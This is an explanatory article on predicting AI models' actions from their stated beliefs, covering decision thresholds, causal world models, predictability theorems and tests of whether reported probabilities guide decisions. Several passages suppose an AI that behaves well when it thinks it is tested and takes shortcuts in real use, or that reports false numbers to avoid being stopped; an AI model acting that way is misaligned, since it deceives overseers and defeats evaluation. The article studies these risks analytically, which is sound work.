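# Predicting an AI model's behaviour from what it says it believes

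## How a stated belief becomes a predicted action

Belief-based prediction is a way to predict what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will do in a setting where nobody has tested it. An observer asks the model what it believes, combines the answer with what they know about its goals, and infers how it will act. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, and that developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some only converse, while others work as agents that also run code, search the web or change files on someone's behalf.

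People predict one another in the same way. If a woman hears a colleague say that the 8:15 train is not running, and she knows that he has to be at work by nine, she expects to find him at the bus stop. She can predict this even if she has never seen what he does when there are no trains.

Developers rely on testing, which is the more direct method, but a test covers only the settings that someone thought of and was able to build. A deployed model meets documents, tools and requests that no tester wrote, and some settings are too dangerous to stage. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) argue for describing AI systems in terms of beliefs and goals because this supports reasonable predictions about new situations, including those where thorough safety testing is infeasible. They borrow an example from biology, in which a bear hibernates as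 if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. An observer who describes the bear this way can guess what bears will do as the climate warms, which a record of past winters alone would not allow.

### The chain of assumptions

Suppose that a company has an AI agent clear space on a full server. One folder holds customer records, and an observer would like to know whether the agent will delete it. The observer asks the agent whether a backup of the folder exists. The agent answers that one almost certainly does, and the observer predicts that the folder will go. This prediction rests on five assumptions:

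1. The model reports a belief. A belief here is what a model takes to be the case, as its actions and answers show it, and often it is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A stock phrase about the importance of backups would not count.
2. The report matches the belief. An agent that expects trouble for admitting doubt might overstate its confidence.
3. The belief lasts until the action. If the agent opens a log in the meantime and reads that the last backup failed, its earlier answer is out of date.
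4. The model wants something that the observer knows. In this case the agent wants to free up space without losing data.
5. The model acts on both. An agent can be sure of the backup, want the space, and still leave the folder alone because its training made it shy of deleting anything.

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If each of the five held nine times in ten, independently, all of them would hold in only about 59% of cases. The assumptions are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A prediction can also come true by luck when an assumption fails. Still, an observer who is fairly confident at every step should be much less confident in the conclusion.

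### From belief and desire to action

Decision theorists write the last two assumptions as a single rule, that an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent favours an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes the action. Bellot and colleagues define a belief in this form, as a probabilistic statement derived from the agent's internal model of the world, such as 80% confidence that a certain decision will lead to a certain event.

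Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a case small enough to work by hand. An action gains r points if some event occurs and loses one point if it does not. Declining gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the model gives to the event, the expected gain from acting is

p × r − (1 − p) × 1

and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). That fraction is the decision threshold, the degree of belief above which the model takes the action.

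Suppose a model reports 30%. With r = 4, the threshold is 20% and the model should act, because its expected gain is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5 points. With r = 1 and the same belief, the threshold is 50% and the model should decline, because it would expect to lose 0.4 points. Knowing the reported 30% also lets an observer calculate that the prize must be a little over 2.33 points before the model acts, which they could not work out from only seeing it decline at r = 1.

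Smolin and Wilder also give models a medical version of the problem, in which the model decides whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and missing a sick patient is r times as bad as testing a healthy one. The formula for the threshold is the same as in the gambling version. They set r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, so a model that puts the patient's risk at 30% should order the test unless r is 2.

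This calculation may not describe the model. The threshold of 1/(r + 1) holds for an agent that cares only about the average result, and an agent that dislikes risk would want better odds. It is also unclear how much a language model values points. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that economists get honest forecasts from people by paying for accuracy, but a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it if it could. The observer has to hope that the model has learned to pursue whatever goal its instructions set.

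The calculation also assumes that the 30% stays the same when r changes. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) contrast belief with acceptance, in which an agent treats a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not it believes the claim. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay steady across contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. If the model's 30% reflects acceptance, an observer who obtained it at low stakes cannot assume it will be the same at high stakes.

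### Honest and wrong

In the server example, the prediction depended on what the agent believed about the backup, not on the backup itself. A model is honest if its reports match its beliefs, and accurate if its beliefs match the facts. Predicting a model's actions from its reports requires the model to be honest, even if its beliefs are wrong.

An observer can correctly predict what an agent will do from a belief that is false. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with one's other beliefs, were true. The definition doesn't require the belief to be true. Suppose the backup failed last month and the agent doesn't know it. The agent reports that a backup exists, so the observer predicts that it will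 delete the folder, and it does, even though the report was false.

Now suppose the agent has the same mistaken belief that a backup exists, but says there is none, perhaps because its training rewarded cautious-sounding replies. The observer expects the agent to spare the folder, but the agent deletes it because it believes there is a backup. Since the agent's statement was true, checking it against the server would only have made the observer more confident in the wrong prediction.

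An observer who wants to predict results as well as actions also needs to know the facts. The agent's belief and goal are enough to predict that it will delete the folder, but predicting that the company will lose its records requires knowing that there is no backup.

### What "belief" can mean for a language model

Predicting a language model's behaviour from its beliefs assumes that it has beliefs, which many people doubt, but this assumes less than it may seem to if we adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first uses its physical make-up, as a chemist does. The second uses its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. The third, which he called the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe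 and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For Dennett, anything for which this strategy gives many reliable predictions is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He had already written in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

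Dennett's working rule for attributing beliefs was to credit a system with all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. A false belief then needs a special explanation, which itself consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool still rightly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The rule matters for belief reports because no observer can ask a model about everything. Someone who predicts that an agent will delete a folder assumes that it knows what a folder is and which command removes one. The rule is less reliable when the model may have missed something or picked up something false, so those are the cases in which it is worth asking the model what it believes.

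Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for an action is a belief together with a desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. Davidson added that the reason must cause the action, since a person may have several good reasons to do something and act on only one of them. A prediction therefore has to rest on a belief that moves the agent to act, not just one that would justify the action. Even then, Davidson would not have promised much precision, because he denied that strict laws connect reasons with actions and resisted putting such explanations in the terms of a predictive science.

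Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this tradition, which philosophers call interpretationism, to language models. Their definition, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or any particular machinery inside the system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a case that fits it well. In a simulated town whose residents are programs built around a language model, the designers gave one resident the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went around town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do at the party. These conversations would seem largely unrelated if we didn't attribute that goal to the resident.

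In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder notes that one can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences, so the attribution has to meet some standard of rationality. He takes his standard from a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which states that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function under some set of probabilities. One may call those probabilities the agent's beliefs.

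Others prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it tracks the truth, fits with the model's other such states, works the same way across subjects, and guides the model's output. Prediction requires the last condition on any account of belief.

Murray Shanahan is the best-known sceptic about such language. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) imagines a simple question-answering program that correctly replies that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. A person who gives this answer can look at a map, ask someone else or think again, but the program has only a model of which words are likely to follow which. Shanahan argues that it can know "Burundi" is a likely next word without knowing where Burundi is, and that an encyclopedia holds the same fact without believing it. Some readers took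 him to mean that language models can never have beliefs. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) corrects them, explaining that his concern is with the proper use of the word. He writes that the need for caution lessens as a system gains the ability to see, retrieve web pages, run code or move about, because "belief" is normally used of creatures that find things out and change what they do. The word therefore suits agents better than bare text predictors, and agents are the systems whose actions an observer most needs to foresee.

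Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, count Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer among the critics who attribute the abilities of language models to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. If those critics are right, a model might answer a question by matching the wording of the question and choose an action by matching the wording of the task, with no connection between the two. The answer would then give an observer no basis for predicting the action.

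Part of the case for this view rests on a weak inference, that a system which learned by predicting text can do nothing but predict text. Millière and Buckner call this a fallacy, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to concluding that humans cannot track the truth because evolution selected them for reproduction. These replies show only that a language model could have beliefs that guide its actions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has them. In the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single inferred degree of belief predicted both answers and decisions well.

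Some writers prefer to say that a model plays a role. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) restates this view, on which a chatbot's first-person talk is a kind of pretend play and not a sign of an inner self. This changes little for prediction as long as the model plays the same role when it answers and when it acts. If new instructions change the role in between, the report describes a role the model is no longer playing. It is therefore safest to attach a belief report to one instance of a model, meaning one run with the particular text in its context, and to treat it as a further assumption that the report applies to other instances.

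### Three kinds of report

In most of the examples so far, the model reports a belief about the world, such as the state of a patient's kidneys or whether a folder has a backup. The report supplies the probability in the expected-utility rule. An observer can often check the report against the facts, but this only tests whether it is accurate, not whether the model is honest.

A model can also report on its own situation, such as which tools it has, whether anyone is checking its work, or whether it is in a test. These beliefs can change its behaviour even when everything else stays the same. For example, a shortcut might gain a model one point if nobody checks and lose it nine if somebody does. The shortcut is worth taking only if the model puts the chance of a check below 10%. A model that puts the chance at 50% in the laboratory and 5% in real use will avoid the shortcut in every test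 and take it in real use, even though its goals are the same. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, cites evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

Finally, an observer can ask the model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether it would delete the folder. With this method, called self-prediction, the observer doesn't need to know what the model wants or do any arithmetic. But the model's answer may not come from the beliefs and desires that will produce its action. It may describe what a well-behaved assistant would do, then do something else when it can actually delete the folder.

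## What past behaviour leaves open and a belief report can settle

A long record of a model's actions may fit more than one belief. Suppose the agent from the server example has cleared hundreds of servers, all with working backups, and has deleted the old customer records every time. It may believe that deleting them is harmless because a backup exists, or that nobody ever needs them. On a server where someone has switched the backups off, the agent will keep the records if it was relying on the backup, and delete them if it thinks they are worthless. An observer could learn which belief it holds from one honest answer, but not from watching it clear another hundred servers with backups.

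In their paper on predicting agents from behaviour, Bellot and colleagues prove which of an AI's actions in a new environment an observer can rule out, given unlimited data on what the AI did in its old environment and what resulted. This depends largely on how often the new conditions already occurred in the old environment, and in some cases the observer can rule out nothing.

### World models and interventions

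Bellot and colleagues describe both the world and the AI's picture of it with structural causal models. Such a model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from other variables and from hidden factors that vary by chance. In a model of a hospital, one rule might compute a patient's blood pressure from age and unrecorded habits, and another might use the treatment, the blood pressure and the same habits to determine whether the patient recovers.

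An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses smoke to explain how this differs from observation. Seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not make a fire more likely. Similarly, patients with a certain blood pressure may differ from other patients in many other ways, and a drug that gives everyone that blood pressure does not remove those other differences.

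The AI's world model is the causal picture it acts as if it relies on. Bellot and colleagues need only some structural causal model that matches the AI's behaviour, and make no claim about what goes on inside the system. They assume that the AI chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model, with utility running from 0 to 1. They also assume grounding, which means that the AI's expectations about each decision match what would really happen in the training environment. A grounded AI may still be wrong about any other environment. Grounding is most plausible for an AI that learned by trial and error in the training environment.

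The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated with the AI's own world model. It lies between −1 and 1, and the AI prefers the first decision if the gap is positive and the second if it is negative. An AI is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative has higher expected utility under every world model that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

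### Two world models behind one record

In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease, treatment 0 and treatment 1. Recovery depends on the treatment, on blood pressure (Z, either 0 or 1) and on hidden traits that divide the patients into five equally common types. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds Z at 1. The table shows who recovers in training, and who would recover with Z fixed at 1 according to two possible world models, here called A and B.

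| Patient type (20% each) | Z in training | Recovers in training on 0 / on 1 | Z fixed at 1, model A: on 0 / on 1 | Z fixed at 1, model B: on 0 / on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

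The observer cannot see a patient's type, and no patient gets both treatments. The record therefore contains only shares of patients, such as the 40% who have Z = 1 and recover on treatment 1. Models A and B match on all these shares, and on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the second drug would not change. They differ on the other 60% of patients, because nobody has seen those patients with Z = 1.

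An AI that relies on model A expects success rates of 20% from treatment 0 and 80% from treatment 1, so it gives treatment 1. An AI that relies on model B expects 80% from treatment 0 and 40% from treatment 1, so it gives treatment 0. In training, both would have favoured treatment 1, which cured 60% of patients, compared with 40% for treatment 0.

The table also limits what the AI can expect. The AI must expect treatment 1 to cure the 40% of patients who had Z = 1 and recovered on it, but it could expect the treatment to cure anywhere from none to all of the unseen 60%, so its overall expected cure rate lies between 40% and 100%. The same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 80% for treatment 0. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. This is narrower than the range of −1 to 1 that was possible without any data, but it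 includes zero, so the observer still doesn't know which treatment the AI will choose.

Worst-case bounds like these go back to around 1990, when the statistician James Robins and the economist Charles Manski used them to study treatment effects with incomplete data. Bellot and colleagues apply the method to what an AI believes about those effects.

### How much the record must contain

Theorem 1 of the paper turns the example into a general test. In the simplest case the outcome is either success or failure, and the AI has no information about the individual patient. After an intervention that sets Z to the value z, the observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when there is another decision d for which

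P_d(z and success) > P_d*(z and success) + 1 − P_d*(z)

P_d stands for the shares of training cases under decision d. The left side is the worst that d could do after the intervention. The right side is the best that d* could do, because it counts every case in which Z had some other value as a success. If no pair of decisions passes the test, two world models that favour different decisions always fit the record, so a better analysis of the same data would not help. The full theorem also takes into account what the AI can see about each case.

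The test depends heavily on how often Z had the value z in training. If Z = z in a share q of cases under each decision, the test requires d to have had a higher success rate than d* in those cases, by more than (1 − q)/q. When q is 90%, an advantage of just over 11 percentage points is enough. When q is 50%, the advantage would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. In this simplest case, a record in which the new condition held half the time or less can never rule anything out. In the medical example, the cure rate among patients with Z = 1 was 100% under treatment 1 and 50% under treatment 0. That 50-point advantage would be enough if more than two thirds of the patients had Z = 1, but only 40% did.

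Theorem 2 extends the test to an AI that is grounded in several environments, including ones where someone has already fixed part of what the new setting will fix. Suppose the new hospital gives everyone the second drug and puts everyone on a low-salt diet, which 90% of patients follow anyway, whatever their blood pressure. In the original record, only 36% of patients match the new setting in both respects. If the AI has also trained in a clinic where everyone takes the second drug, 90% of that clinic's patients match, and an advantage of just over 11 points is again enough. The observer may also combine the worst case for one treatment from one environment with the best case for the other treatment from another, if that gives a narrower range. The range is never wider than the one from the original environment alone.

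These theorems assume that the AI knows exactly what has changed. Theorem 3 covers an AI that knows only that something about blood pressure is different in the new hospital. Since the record never shows the same patient at two levels of blood pressure, the AI could believe that each recovery depended on the level that patient had. It might then expect every patient in the new hospital to have a level at which treatment 0 fails and treatment 1 succeeds. A world model with the opposite expectation fits the record equally well. The preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1 whatever the record contains, so past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

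Theorem 4 shows that some information about the new patients makes the AI more predictable. Suppose the new patients are older, and the AI learns that 90% of them have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with Z = 1, the gap in favour of treatment 1 then lies between −0.55 and 1. The AI may be more predictable than this, because Theorem 4 does not give the narrowest possible range.

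Behaviour reveals even less about whether an AI considers its own decisions fair. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the AI would expect the same outcome had that person belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Suppose an AI approves loans, and 70% of the approved applicants from one group repay. The AI might believe that none of these people would have repaid had they belonged to the other group, or that all of them would have. The difference it perceives could therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so no record of behaviour could show that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair. The record does place some limits on a related belief, which is how much harm the AI expects its decisions to do compared with a default decision.

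### Loosening the assumptions

Real systems will not meet these assumptions exactly, and Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example for several weaker versions. One is approximate grounding, where the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly off. If its probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the possible range of the preference gap widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. They estimated these figures by random sampling, which can miss the extremes. Moving the probabilities by the full 0.1 in the worst direction for each treatment gives a range of [−0.6, 0.9].

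An AI may also fail to maximise expected utility exactly. Bellot and colleagues model this with a margin λ, the amount by which one decision must beat another before the AI reliably rejects the worse one. The observer then has to show that the gap exceeds λ rather than just zero. With a margin of 0.1, an advantage of 0.05 would be too small to support a prediction.

The problem is more serious if the AI has learned to pursue something other than the outcome in the record. The medical AI might have its own notion of health, which usually agrees with the biomarker that the hospital measures. With no known agreement between the two, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1. If the AI's notion indicates health with a probability of at least 0.9 whenever the biomarker does, the gap lies between −0.64 and 0.82. Even perfect agreement about the patients whom the biomarker classes as healthy would only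 narrow it to between −0.6 and 0.8. That is still wider than in the original example, because the AI might class the other patients differently from the biomarker.

Knowing the causal structure helps the observer predict what the AI will do. If nothing hidden influenced both blood pressure and recovery, the training patients with Z = 1 would be representative of patients whose Z a drug has fixed at 1. Their success rates were 50% on treatment 0 and 100% on treatment 1, so an AI that believed there was no such hidden influence would give treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that some recorded variable accounts for the hidden influences, also narrows the range. However, the AI has to share this assumption, and they suggest telling the AI about it.

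All of these results hold for unlimited data and for systems in which no variable affects itself through a feedback loop. They also don't cover an AI that follows a rule regardless of expected utility, such as one that developers have trained never to choose a harmful action. An observer who knows the rule could make predictions about such an AI that don't follow from the theorems.

### What an agent reveals across many tasks

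An observer who can vary the environment, or the agent's goals, learns more than one who only watches. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that perform well under many different interventions on their environment. If the observer knows such an agent's utility, the agent's choices across these interventions reveal a causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to it.

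The experimenter looks for the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose one treatment works only when a hidden condition is present, another works only when it is absent, and the experimenter makes the condition present with probability α. If the agent switches treatments at α = 0.4, it must expect 0.4 times the first cure rate to equal 0.6 times the second, so it believes the cure rates are in a ratio of 3 to 2. The experimenter can infer the rest of the agent's causal model by repeating this with other interventions. The theorem applies to decisions that affect the utility directly, without a chain of further consequences. It also requires knowing the utility, because many combinations of a goal and a world model can explain the same behaviour.

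*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. For example, a robot might be able to press a button that opens a door 30% of the time. An observer offers it a choice between two goals: that the door opens at most r times in 100 presses, or that it opens more than r times. When r is small, a competent robot chooses "more than r", and as r increases, it switches to the other goal near r = 30. The observer can estimate the 30% from this switch without pressing the button. Repeating the procedure for every action and state gives the observer a model that predicts how the environment will respond.

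The estimates improve as the agent copes with longer sequences of sub-goals. If n is the length of these sequences, P is the true probability of a transition and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, this error bound is 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no bound on their error, but the average error was low and fell as n increased, at about the predicted rate. By contrast, an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action can act optimally without a world model, and its choices place no limits on what the transition probabilities might be.

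The original proof covers agents that see the full state of their environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate stays below one half, and to some environments the agent sees only partly.

These theorems help less with prediction than the phrase "contain world models" might suggest. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, determines a model of the environment. They don't show that the agent uses such a model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows. Their procedure also recovers how the environment really works, up to some error, but predicting a mistaken agent requires knowing what it gets wrong. To recover the agent's own model of the environment, one has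 to assume that it acts competently according to that model.

Adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two features of an environment always change together. An agent can pursue any goal there without knowing which feature causes the other, but it will need to know once someone intervenes on one of them. A general agent can therefore have an excellent model of its training environment and still leave the observer as uncertain as the medical AI does.

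### What an honest answer adds

Bellot and colleagues leave the AI's statements out of their analysis. They mention that one could ask a language model which action it would consider best after an intervention, but they doubt that its answer would match its behaviour. The rest of this argument extends their medical example and is not a result of their paper.

Suppose the observer asks the AI how likely each treatment is to succeed if a drug holds Z at 1. If the AI honestly answers 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, it will give treatment 1. If it honestly answers 80% and 40%, it will give treatment 0. The observer could not predict this choice from the record, but can predict it from the two reported probabilities. As in the server example, the probabilities don't have to be accurate. If the patients really follow model A, an AI that honestly reports model B's numbers will still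 give treatment 0, and an observer who knows the facts can correct the AI before anyone takes the drug.

The observer has to ask about the intervention. If the observer asks how often past patients with Z = 1 recovered, the AI will answer 50% for treatment 0 and 100% for treatment 1, whichever of the two models it relies on. These answers would be honest and accurate, but an observer who used them to predict an AI with model B would expect the wrong treatment.

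An AI's answers may also be imprecise, because it rounds them or because they vary with the wording of the question. If each answer may differ from the AI's actual belief by up to e, an AI that reports 20% and 80% could have a belief as high as 0.2 + e about treatment 0 and as low as 0.8 − e about treatment 1. The true gap is then at least 0.6 − 2e. In general, the prediction holds if the reported gap is larger than 2e. If the AI reports model A's numbers, the prediction therefore holds for errors below 30 percentage points in each answer, and if it reports model B's, for errors below 20. These limits are for the worst case, since errors in the same direction partly cancel. If the AI also needs a margin λ before it reliably rejects the worse treatment, the reported gap must exceed 2e + λ.

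In practice, the errors in a model's reported beliefs may be small enough for the reports to predict its decisions. Smolin and Wilder used only a model's probability answers to predict its decisions in kidney screening, a social deduction game and forecasts of social-science experiments. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Whether models answer as reliably about an intervention they have never encountered is a separate question.

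A belief report can help even where, by Theorem 3, the observer can infer nothing from past behaviour. An AI that knows only that "something about blood pressure" has changed must still assume something about the new hospital to make a choice, and the observer can ask what success rates it expects there. The answer may be a guess, but it predicts the AI's choice if the AI acts on the same guess.

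An honest answer about the wrong outcome may not be enough to predict an AI's choice. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the biomarker in at least 90% of the cases that the biomarker classes as healthy. If it reports biomarker success rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, it could expect as little as 0.9 × 80% = 72% success by its own standard from treatment 1, and as much as 100% from treatment 0. The observer therefore can't tell which it will choose, despite the large reported gap. If the AI also classed as ill at least 90% of the patients whom the biomarker classes as ill, it could expect at most 28% success from treatment 0, and the observer could predict that it would choose treatment 1.

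### A lie that fits the record

An AI that relies on model B could report model A's numbers, perhaps because it expects the hospital to stop it from giving treatment 0. The observer would hear 20% and 80% and wrongly predict treatment 1. No training record would expose the lie, because the record fits model A perfectly. A history of true answers wouldn't expose it either, because under both models the AI would correctly say that treatment 0 cured 40% of past patients and treatment 1 cured 60%. The false report may also be unintentional. An AI that has learned to repeat a textbook figure, but chooses treatments by other means, would mislead the observer in the same way.

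We can detect some false reports from the record. A grounded AI cannot honestly say that treatment 1 would succeed in 30% of cases, because it knows that the 40% of patients who had Z = 1 and recovered on treatment 1 would still recover. An answer outside the possible range (20% to 80% for treatment 0, 40% to 100% for treatment 1) shows that the AI is dishonest or not grounded. Every pair of answers within those ranges fits some world model.

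Each range is 60 percentage points wide, which is the share of patients whom nobody has seen with Z = 1. The wider the range, the more an honest answer can tell the observer, and the further a false one can be from the truth without contradicting the record. If 95% of the training patients had Z = 1, each range would be only 5 points wide, so the observer would have little need to ask and a false answer could do little damage. If the nature of the change is unknown, each range runs from 0% to 100%, so the observer depends entirely on the AI's answer and has nothing to check it against.

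The observer could give the second drug to a few patients and see which treatment the AI chooses. This would expose the lie, but the report was supposed to make testing the new setting unnecessary. Without that test, the observer needs other evidence that the AI is honest, such as its internal states, or its answers to other questions where it had a reason to lie and the observer knew what it believed.

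## How to ask for a belief and check that it guides decisions

An AI could give a false report that fits its whole training record, as the hospital example showed, so an observer needs to check its reports against its choices. This is easier with language models than with people, because an observer can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time in a fresh context with no memory of its earlier answers. The observer can ask for decisions in the same way and measure how the model's reports relate to its choices.

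### From a question to a number

The question should be about an outcome that clearly either holds or doesn't. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient in a sentence or two, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and ask for the probability that he has moderate or greater structural heart disease. If they asked whether his heart was healthy, the model and the observer could mean different things by "healthy".

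The observer then asks for a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed format that a program can read. The question includes the evidence but no actions or payoffs, because mentioning them might shift the model's answer.

A single answer is only a sample. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question in fresh contexts, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. If the answers vary independently, averaging five of them reduces the standard deviation to a little over 4 points. However, averaging reduces only random variation. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. A model may also consistently give one answer to one wording and a different answer to another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore asked some questions in three wordings,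 including "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that".

Next, the observer presents the same evidence in a new context and asks for a decision. Asking people what they believe can change what they do next, since someone who has just said "70%" may feel bound to act on it. Using a new context keeps the model's report from influencing its decision in this way, but the report and the decision then come from two instances, which may have reached different beliefs.

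The observer may also ask for the probability again alongside the decision, to see whether it has moved. Some movement will be chance. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, calculate how much to expect. If single answers have a standard deviation of σ, one new answer will differ from the average of five earlier ones by about

√(2/π) × √(σ² + σ²/5)

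on average. For σ = 10 percentage points, this is 8.7 points. A smaller average difference would be no evidence that the belief had changed.

If the task states its payoffs, an observer can work out which action follows from the model's reported belief and count how often the model chooses differently. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this with six small models, of 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a college decides whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced this to between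 5% and 8% in three of the models. Training on examples of correct decisions reduced errors in all six.

These disagreements are hard to interpret because the stated probability may not be the belief behind the choice, or the model may have ignored the payoffs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions evidence that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies, which supports the second explanation. Checking the stated probability on its own requires a test that works whatever the model's preferences are.

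### Two tests that work whatever the model wants

Yamin and colleagues, in their paper on medical decisions, propose two tests of whether a model's reported belief guides its decisions. One checks for sufficiency, which means that the reported belief contains all the information about the outcome that the model's action reveals.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 24 of those 40 are ill, but only 6 of the other 60 are, then the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its reports. Sufficiency requires that, among patients with the same reported chance, the diagnosis is unrelated to who is ill. If that held here, about 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 would be ill.

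The reports don't have to be accurate. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would still pass as long as it diagnosed the disease equally often in ill and healthy patients.

The observer doesn't need to know the model's utilities either. The more weight an agent gives to avoiding missed illnesses over false alarms, the more patients it will diagnose. But whatever its utilities, it has no reason to treat two patients differently if it believes the same thing about both. Any remaining difference in how it treats them is random and unrelated to who is ill.

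This reasoning doesn't require the agent to be perfectly rational. Yamin and colleagues prove it for agents that choose the probabilities q of their actions so as to maximise

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and C is a penalty that makes some patterns of choice costly. One form of C gives an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes slips. Another gives an agent that stays close to a default habit, much as some training methods keep a model close to its earlier version. Sufficiency also holds for an agent that weighs losses more heavily than gains or distorts probabilities in its head, so the risk aversion that upsets the threshold calculation does no harm here.

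The proof assumes that the agent cares only about what it does and how things turn out, not about other details of the case. Without this assumption, no behaviour could fail the check, since an observer could always suppose that the agent likes making the decisions it made for those particular patients. A failure may therefore have a harmless cause. For example, a model that diagnosed every smoker out of habit would fail if its reports gave smoking too little weight. Random variation in the reports can also cause a failure, because one noisy answer may poorly reflect the belief behind the decision.

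A model can pass the sufficiency test even if an observer who knew only its reports could not predict its choices. For example, a model that diagnosed patients by room number would pass, because room numbers have nothing to do with heart disease. The other test, for monotonicity, checks whether choices move with reports. If there are only two actions, the model should take one of them more often as the reported probability rises.

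With three actions the test needs more care. Yamin and colleagues let the model diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, and deferring may well be most common in the middle of the range. They give each action a score between 0 and 1 for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average score of the model's choices should then rise with its reports. For example:

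| Reported probability | Rules out (score 0) | Defers (score 0.5) | Diagnoses (score 1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.15 |
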